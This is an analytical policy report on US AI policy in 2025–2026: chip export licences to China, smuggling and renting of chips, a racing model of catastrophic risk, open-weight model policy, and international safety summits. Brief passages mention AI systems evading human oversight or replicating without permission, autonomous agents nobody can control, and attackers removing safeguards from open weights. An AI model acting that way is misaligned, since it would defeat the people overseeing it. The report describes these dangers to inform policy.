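American officials approved the sale of far more chips than China received. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, announced the release of licence records on 19 November 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to sell 3.4 million Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese customers, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Commerce Department approved about 880,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The records list approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

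In July 2026 Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries the following month, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had not approved large-scale imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. In July officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to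 use Chinese chips first for running finished models.

The computing power these chips would add can be compared with what Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, already supplies. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators within China in the first half of 2026, but it names no source. Depending on the model, a recent Huawei chip has roughly a third to four-fifths of the H200's peak speed, so those shipments were equivalent to between 572,000 ÷ 3 = 191,000 and 572,000 × 0.8 = 458,000 H200s. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong therefore equal about 8 months of Huawei's shipments on the higher figure (600,000 ÷ 458,000 × 6 months) and 19 months on the lower.

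| Stage | Chips | Months of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers sought US licences | 3.4 million | 45 to 107 |
| US approved | 880,000 | 12 to 28 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 8 to 19 |
| Beijing's reported limit | Fewer than 200,000 | At most 3 to 6 |
| Delivered, assuming five companies with 10,000 each | 50,000 | 1 to 2 |

This comparison covers only peak speed, so it understates the H200's value for training, where the chip also benefits from faster memory and better software than its Chinese rivals have. It overstates the percentage that H200s would add to China's total AI computing power, because Huawei isn't China's only supplier. But both errors are probably much smaller than the gap between the rows. Treating 880,000 approvals as deliveries would overstate the effect more than tenfold.

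Nvidia's accounts support the lower figures. It sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, in the quarter ending on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips. A stockpile of 600,000 would be worth at least $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the reported sales unless Nvidia recorded many of its sales elsewhere or in other quarters. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these products to China and that its sales forecast included none.

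### Chips that China rented or smuggled

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the US tightened limits on sales to China. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a Blackwell chip could apparently rent time on one in one of these countries. The Commerce Department now claims its 2023 rules already banned this, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable.

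Renting chips abroad matters more to the effect of the turn than the H200 does, because it gave Chinese developers access to better chips and was possible much earlier. The practice began under Biden, but the Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips most of the host countries could import. In May 2025 the administration chose not to enforce that rule, and it put no general limit on remote access in its place until November 2026. After the new rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*), which suggests that Chinese companies had been using this access. But nobody has published a reliable count of how much computing power they rented, and American allies had objected to the Diffusion Rule so strongly that another president might have weakened it too.

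Smuggling was a third source of chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Most of that year's smuggling happened before Trump was elected, so the turn did not start the problem. US authorities have spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

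A recent study found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, the Indian Express reported. This is evidence that the ban on selling Blackwells to China did not stop Chinese developers from using them. The patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad, because a chip would leave the same pattern in either place.

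High prices suggest that smuggled and rented chips did not meet the demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. American controls and Beijing's own limits on imports therefore still limited China's computing power in 2026.

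### Would American chips have slowed Huawei?

Some supporters of chip sales expect them to keep China behind, because a Chinese developer that buys from Nvidia gives Huawei less money and has less reason to write software for Huawei's chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

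The Townhall column compares Huawei's growth to the satellite industry after 1998. Congress placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles that year, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. Huawei's accelerator total rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

That growth doesn't show that selling more chips would have slowed Huawei, because the Chinese government also steered companies toward domestic suppliers. By limiting H200s mainly to training and reserving other work for Chinese chips, Beijing could use American hardware where Huawei was weakest and still guarantee Huawei a market. Sales on those terms would help China's AI developers without much harming its chipmakers. Chip sales can make China dependent on American hardware only if Beijing allows it, and Beijing had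 kept most of the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

The events of 2025 and 2026 give poor support to the second part of the same argument, that two countries which rely on each other's technology have more reason to avoid a confrontation. Washington cut off sales of the H20 chip and restored them within about three months, which gave China a reason to distrust American supply. China could see its reliance on Nvidia as a weakness to remove quickly, and chip sales would then do little to reduce rivalry.

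### From chips to shorter tests

For chip sales to raise catastrophic risk through racing, Chinese developers must receive the chips and use them to build better models. The American lead must then shrink, and American developers must respond by testing less or releasing sooner. Finally, they must skip tests that would have caught something dangerous.

More computing power helps developers build better models, but how much it helps depends on the number of chips. A large Chinese company reportedly received 10,000 H200s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would take about four years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. The 75,000 that the US approved for Alibaba would take a little over six months. Even a small delivery helps, because a company can combine new chips with those it already has, but only the larger number would make it practical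 to train a model with that much computation on H200s alone.

Extra computing power also lets a developer reach a given size of training run sooner. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that doubles its computing power gets there ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years (about five months) sooner, and one that adds 10% gets there about three weeks sooner. The permitted chips could therefore have narrowed the American lead noticeably if they had all arrived, but a delivery equal to a few weeks of Huawei's output could not have narrowed it much.

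The lag of Chinese models behind American ones fits this. Epoch AI has estimated an average lag of seven months since 2023, and CAISI's 2026 estimates were eight months overall and four in cyberattack skills. These figures don't reflect the H200 decision, because the first large deliveries came in August, after the developers had trained the models. But developers could have trained them on rented Blackwells, so not enforcing the limits on other countries may have shortened the lag.

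There is better evidence that officials respond to the idea of a race. Trump cited America's lead over China when he cancelled the May 2026 signing of his order on advanced models. No Chinese company had yet received a licensed H200 chip, so fear of China delayed a modest safety measure without any change in the number of chips China had.

American developers also have closer competitors than Chinese developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI compete for the same customers and are often only weeks or a few months apart, so a developer tempted to shorten its tests usually has an American rival to worry about first. A drop in the Chinese lag from eight months to seven would give it only a little more reason to hurry.

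### Does a smaller lead raise the risk?

The best-known formal argument that an AI race increases the risk of disaster is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its model, several teams compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The probability of avoiding disaster is then the winner's *s*.

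Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, so its expected gain from overtaking is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected gain is *s*(1 − *e*). It will overtake if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*. To prevent this, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, which leaves a 1 − Δ/*e* chance of disaster, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*.

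With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.3, the safety level falls to 0.6 and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can measure the American lead or Chinese hostility on this scale, but they show how a fairly small change in the lead could matter.

Under the same formula, the argument for dependence holds only if chip sales reduce enmity by a larger proportion than they reduce the lead. If sales cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.375, both would fall by a quarter and the chance of disaster would stay at 20%. Enmity also affects which rival matters most. An American competitor that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese competitor with an enmity of 1 would push that level down to 0.4,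 even though it is 0.4 behind.

The result depends on teams knowing how close they are to each other in capability. In another version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all teams choose the same level of safety regardless of the actual gap. The model also treats the race as a single contest with one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and can correct some of their mistakes.

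Other plausible assumptions reverse the result. If luck partly decides who wins, a team far behind may have almost no chance unless it abandons safety and tries a risky shortcut, while a team close behind can hope to win carefully and so has more to lose from being reckless. A very large lead could also tempt the leader to seize lasting power, or push its rival into sabotage or war. Two nearly level countries might find it easier to agree on limits, because neither can be confident of winning.

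More chips in China could raise risk even if they had no effect on racing. The Future of Life Institute grades Chinese developers well below the leading American ones on safety. If these developers get closer to the frontier, they will have dangerous capabilities sooner and with fewer safeguards, even if American companies test as much as before. This is a stronger reason to worry about chip sales than the racing argument because it doesn't depend on how rivals respond to each other. It still depends on how many chips arrive, and by December 2026 China had received only a small fraction of those the US government had approved.

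## Did government support for open-weight models raise the risk of misuse?

Government support for open-weight models had probably added little to the risk of misuse by late 2026. The federal government had never restricted the release of model weights, and the Action Plan put little money into open models. Most of the important releases since the plan came from Chinese companies, or from American companies that had their own reasons for releasing them. The clearest practical change came in August 2026, when the White House exempted open models from its voluntary safety tests. That exemption would matter much more if an American company released an open model as capable as the best closed ones.

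### What the plan asked for

The Action Plan gave several reasons for favouring open models, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. Startups can adapt them freely, businesses can use them on data too sensitive to send to another company, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also hoped that American open models would become standards abroad. It left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and made five recommendations to federal agencies.

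| Recommendation | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build a better financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts | No clear result |
| Give researchers more access to private computing, models and data through a pilot programme | The pilot had begun in January 2024 |
| Set up a lean, lasting organisation to run that programme | Done in September 2026 |
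| Publish a new national plan for AI research | Apparently still overdue in August 2026 |
| Bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models | No clear result |

None of these recommendations involves paying or asking a company to publish a frontier model. The programme in the second and third rows is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NSF, the government's main funder of basic science, started it under Biden with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. The San Diego Supercomputer Center and a partner in Texas will run the programme's new operations centre (SDSC, 2026). Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) puts the award for the centre at $35 million over five years. The award is meant for coordination, but even if it all went to chips, $7 million a year would buy 175 to 280 of Nvidia's H200s, at $25,000 to $40,000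 each.

There is less evidence that the government acted on the other recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was supposed to organise the work with small businesses. It cited the Action Plan when it called a meeting for March 2026, but the meeting, *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session*, was about telecommunications networks. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House science office still owed an AI plan in August 2026. The office had just published a 24-page strategy that named 15 critical technology areas, with 12 subfields under AI, but did not mention open weights. The office noted that its lists were not comprehensive, but the omission suggests that open models were not yet a high priority across the government.

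The largest direct federal subsidy, which was outside the five recommendations, was the NSF's $75 million for a project in which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI will build fully open models for scientific research. Nvidia committed another $77 million. They announced the project in August 2025, about three weeks after the Action Plan, so officials must have done most of the work on it before the plan came out.

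### The policy it replaced

Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Department to study whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA's resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments. NTIA considered restricting, monitoring, or promoting open weights, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

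NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs and thresholds in advance, track open and closed models against them, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by limiting access to its weights. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before publication. It warned that actively promoting openness could make many of the risks worse and leave the government less able to understand them. However, it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

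Biden's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called "certain advanced closed-weight" models, but not those of open models. The law firm King & Spalding explained that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that, even above that threshold, the controls did not apply to a closed model weaker than the best open one. The security rules for foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights.

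A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre, but not to post them online. Export law has long exempted published information, so dropping the rule in May 2025 removed no barrier to open release.

Official policy moved from monitoring open-weight models without taking a side to mildly promoting them, while the law on publishing weights stayed the same. Some monitoring continued, as CAISI tests Chinese open models and estimates how far they trail American ones, which is much of what NTIA recommended. But the administration's recommendations on open models set no thresholds for intervention, so it is unclear what finding would lead officials to object to a release.

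### Marginal risk and permanent release

An open model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. In its 2024 report, NTIA compared open models with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with open models already available. A model that gives an attacker nothing new compared with any of these alternatives has almost no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

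Suppose an American company releases an open model two months before a Chinese company would have released an equally capable and usable one. Attackers then get that capability two months earlier. If the capability carries a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the earlier release adds about 0.17 percentage points of risk (1% × 2/12). If the Chinese model is already available, the American release adds almost no risk.

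This way of counting can also hide a growing danger. If each of ten releases is 3% more useful to an attacker than the one before, each seems to add little danger, but the last is 34% more useful than the model that preceded all ten (1.03^10 = 1.34). NTIA anticipated part of this problem when it cautioned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another.

Developers can't correct a mistake after release. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do or cut them off. Taking the files down from the original website doesn't remove those copies. Mistral, for example, distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies to each other and no central owner can stop them.

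People also find ways around the safeguards on closed models, but the developer can fix the weakness or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable. An open release is permanent, so the time to test a model is before publication. NTIA also noted that most research on the dangers covers models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may come too late for the restriction to work.

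### Which releases owe anything to the plan?

| Open-weight model | Developer | Release | Likely influence of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | None; it came first |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | Little; OpenAI had announced it in March |
| Nemotron 3 | Nvidia, US | From December 2025 | Little; it continued an older series |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | None |
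| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | August 2026 | Possibly some |

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, on 5 August 2025, 13 days after the Action Plan. Competition from China explains the release better than the plan does. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He announced the project in March, before the plan came out, and postponed the release twice that summer, the second time for more safety tests.

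Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish open models even without government support. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explained that these models let many more companies run AI themselves, which widens the market for Nvidia's chips beyond a few large developers. The administration's support may have helped Nvidia in other ways. According to the same article, Trump and Vance personally intervened in the board's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models.

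Meta is the best test of whether the plan changed developers' decisions, because it had been the leading American advocate of open models. For a year after the plan, it moved away from them. A week after the plan came out, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 the company followed its open Llama models with Muse Spark, which it kept closed. It returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer on 10 August, six days after the White House briefed developers on its review framework. That was too soon for the exemption to have prompted the model's development, though government support may have made the decision to publish easier.

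Chinese developers influenced the supply of open models more than Washington did. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese companies the global default for open weights and criticizes American releases as voluntary and one-off. The institute wants more American open models, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but the record of releases supports its criticism. Europe's open models did not result from American policy either. They include Mistral's models and Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in September 2025 with open weights, training data and methods.

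### How much can the open models do?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, without the usual refusals. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open models.

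The retrained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly raised what was possible in biology, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close to it. This comparison directly measures marginal risk, which was small. OpenAI also asked outside experts to check the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

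The main weakness is that the result covers only the software and training methods available at the time of the tests. Attackers can combine the same weights with better software and methods for years afterwards, and OpenAI can't undo the release. The researchers also measured performance on test questions and simulated tasks, not whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Finally, OpenAI had a conflict of interest, because it was judging a product it wanted to release.

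Other evaluators measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two Chinese open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months in cyberattack skill is at the short end of that range. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. These estimates depend on the choice of tests. Some developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so the true lag may be longer.

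NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" because it is the time a government has to prepare between seeing a danger in a closed model and facing it in an open one. In 2026 the runway was short. The White House finished a framework for reviewing such models on its deadline of 1 August, 116 days after Mythos was announced on 7 April. The fast end of the UK estimate is four months, or about 122 days, so an open model with similar skill could have appeared within a week after the framework was finished.

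Misuse in biology is more worrying. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. By May 2025 Anthropic was no longer confident that this was true of its own best model, and it added stricter safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the model was dangerous. If open models trail by three to seven months in biology, as they do in general and cyber tests, they reached a similar level by about the end of 2025 without those safeguards. This is an extrapolation, since the lag was not measured in biology. These open models were mostly Chinese, so American policy on open weights would not have stopped them.

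### What defenders and researchers gain

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code or patient data to another company. A security team can rehearse against the same model an attacker might use. Academics without a frontier developer's budget can study a model's inner workings, test ways of controlling it and find weaknesses its developer missed. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models can be cheaper and more adaptable, and treats government restriction as a greater danger than the models.

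The events of 2026 strengthened part of this case. CISA went weeks without access to Mythos, and the June directive cut off defenders who were already using Mythos 5. Defenders can depend on an open model because nobody can take it away from them, though the same permanence makes a bad release so dangerous.

How far the benefits to defenders offset the risk depends on the kind of attack. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, so wider access to a model that finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers, provided users install the repairs. A vaccine, by contrast, takes months at best to develop and distribute, even if a model helps design it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar distinction when he objected to a letter in which Huang and other executives urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". According to The Straits Times, he warned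 that sufficiently capable open models could help people misuse public information to spread infectious disease.

Researchers can also do much of their work on how models function, and how to control them, using models well behind the frontier, so the research benefit doesn't require every model to be open. This is a reason to delay releasing weights until testers and defenders have had time with the closed version.

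### The exemption from testing

The administration's August 2026 exemption for open models went against NTIA's 2024 advice more clearly than anything in the Action Plan did. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed Axios' report of the exemption. Even among closed American models, the government would ask to test only those with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the framework, added that open models might face review later if their capabilities rose sharply.

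Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two reasons for the exemption: a review can do little about safeguards that any user can remove, and exempting open models might encourage American companies to build more of them. The first reason is poor because testers can measure what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and that information is most valuable while the developer can still keep the weights private.

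The exemption probably reduced safety only slightly in 2026. The tests were voluntary and covered only hacking, and open models that trailed by four months or more might not have counted as state of the art. The Chinese developers at the front of the field would not have submitted their models for American review under any policy. The added risk was mainly that officials might not examine a future American open model at or near the frontier before its release.

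In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees asked the administration to give American open-weight developers more computing power, which could bring such a release closer. They also wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. That would protect the government's own systems but would not stop an attacker from downloading the models. The White House described its policy to Reuters as "strong support" for open weights, although The Straits Times counted only "a few steps" so far, including public statements and the exemption.

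The Manhattan Institute has proposed a more careful way to promote open models. Congress would protect developers from antitrust suits when they cooperate on security, and in return they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would make more American open-weight models available than the Action Plan has, while adding the pre-release evaluation that the administration's framework leaves out. Without that evaluation, extra computing power for open developers would give officials less time to prepare, and they would learn what a model can do only when everyone else does.

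## Did the Paris summit weaken international coordination on AI safety?

In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to propose common thresholds for severe AI risk before a summit in Paris the following February. The statement governments issued in Paris did not mention thresholds. The summit probably reflected weakening coordination more than it caused it, because nearly all the time for drafting proposals had passed before Trump took office. Technical cooperation continued afterwards, but the United States took a smaller part in it.

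### What Bletchley and Seoul set up

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or by accident, and promised to cooperate, but set no limits, tests or deadlines.

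The working arrangements from the Bletchley summit outlasted the wording agreed there. The British government told Parliament that it had launched the first AI Safety Institute and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three government texts, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration and a statement of intent to build a network of safety institutes. In the third, more specific text, ministers named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by replicating without permission. They said they would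 work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The United States and China also held the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva that month, according to a Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*.

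Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In their mission statement, they planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and bringing in more countries (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

The first joint test showed how much technical work shared thresholds would need. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model at first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes compared their code and found differences in how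 their software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. After they corrected these, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

Singapore, the United States and Britain got different scores for the same model on a school mathematics test, and the same problem would affect a test of dangerous skills. With a threshold of 93%, Singapore would have cleared a model that the other two flagged. On a reading test, the American score was 9.4 percentage points higher than the British one, partly because the American team had put more work into its instructions to the model.

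### What happened in Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, market competition, energy and the environment. The statement's most concrete results were a public-interest AI platform that nine countries founded and plans to study AI's effects on employment and energy use. On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information.

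Vice President Vance told the summit that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. In *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), a host at the American broadcaster NPR remarked that the summits were becoming "less and less about safety". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution.

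The US and the UK declined to sign the summit statement, but China signed. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) takes the American reasons from Vance's speech. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, insisted that AI stay free of "ideological bias", and complained about the cost of European internet rules. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently meaning China.

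The UK gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the UK agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The UK did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Critics doubted that this fully explained the decision. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told Context that it reflected US priorities. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes the common view that Britain wanted to avoid American tariffs, but points to British politics, where the government had come to see AI as a source of growth. The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the decision in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

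The two countries' refusal to sign the statement removed little protection against catastrophe, because the statement contained no thresholds, no duty to test models and no plan for a dangerous release.

### The network after Paris

The network's second joint test examined whether models follow safety rules as well in other languages as in English. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and lists nine of the network's ten members as participants, all but the United States. The US absence therefore can't be a result of the summit, though it could be an early result of the change of president.

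The same nine members ran a third, larger test on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages on fraud and leaks of private information, and a separate set on hacking. On the first set, the better of the two agents tested behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, compared with up to about 99% for models in the earlier conversational tests. The institutes also tried using other models to rate the agents' behaviour. These ratings differed from human reviewers' ratings in roughly a quarter of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

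Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the exercise was meant to improve test methods rather than to rate particular models. They anonymised the models, so the public could not learn from the results whether any one of them was dangerous. The exercise also left out biological weapons and loss of control, the dangers most prominent in the Seoul ministers' statement.

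The US stayed in the network. Its representatives attended a meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Government, and it was still a member in December, when the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's appointment as coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the renaming as one of a series of similar changes. The network's founders had written about minimising harm, while the 2025 announcement put more weight on public trust and AI adoption.

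In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to make scores comparable and how to draw out a model's full abilities, the two problems that the first joint test had exposed. It also builds on guidance from NIST, so the network was still using American technical work.

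### The report, New Delhi and the UN

The International AI Safety Report also continued. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) states that these advisers gave only technical feedback and that the report endorses no particular policy. Bengio confirmed that the US, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second, though it had commented on earlier drafts. The refusal was largely symbolic, since independent experts write the report, but American officials can now more easily distance themselves from its findings.

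India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the US signed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and found no concrete commitments in the text. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) later counted 89 countries and the EU, including every member of the G7. AI companies made two voluntary commitments of their own. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The US was still willing to coordinate on AI, but its firmest arrangement in New Delhi was about competition with China.

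The UN offers another forum. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, but neither can bind a developer. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, while the White House opposes international ground rules. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, judged in September that this opposition had left Washington nearly alone.

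### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose.

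Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These closely match the dangers ministers named in the Seoul statement, which China did not join. In November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him and reports that the countries were still establishing the channel.

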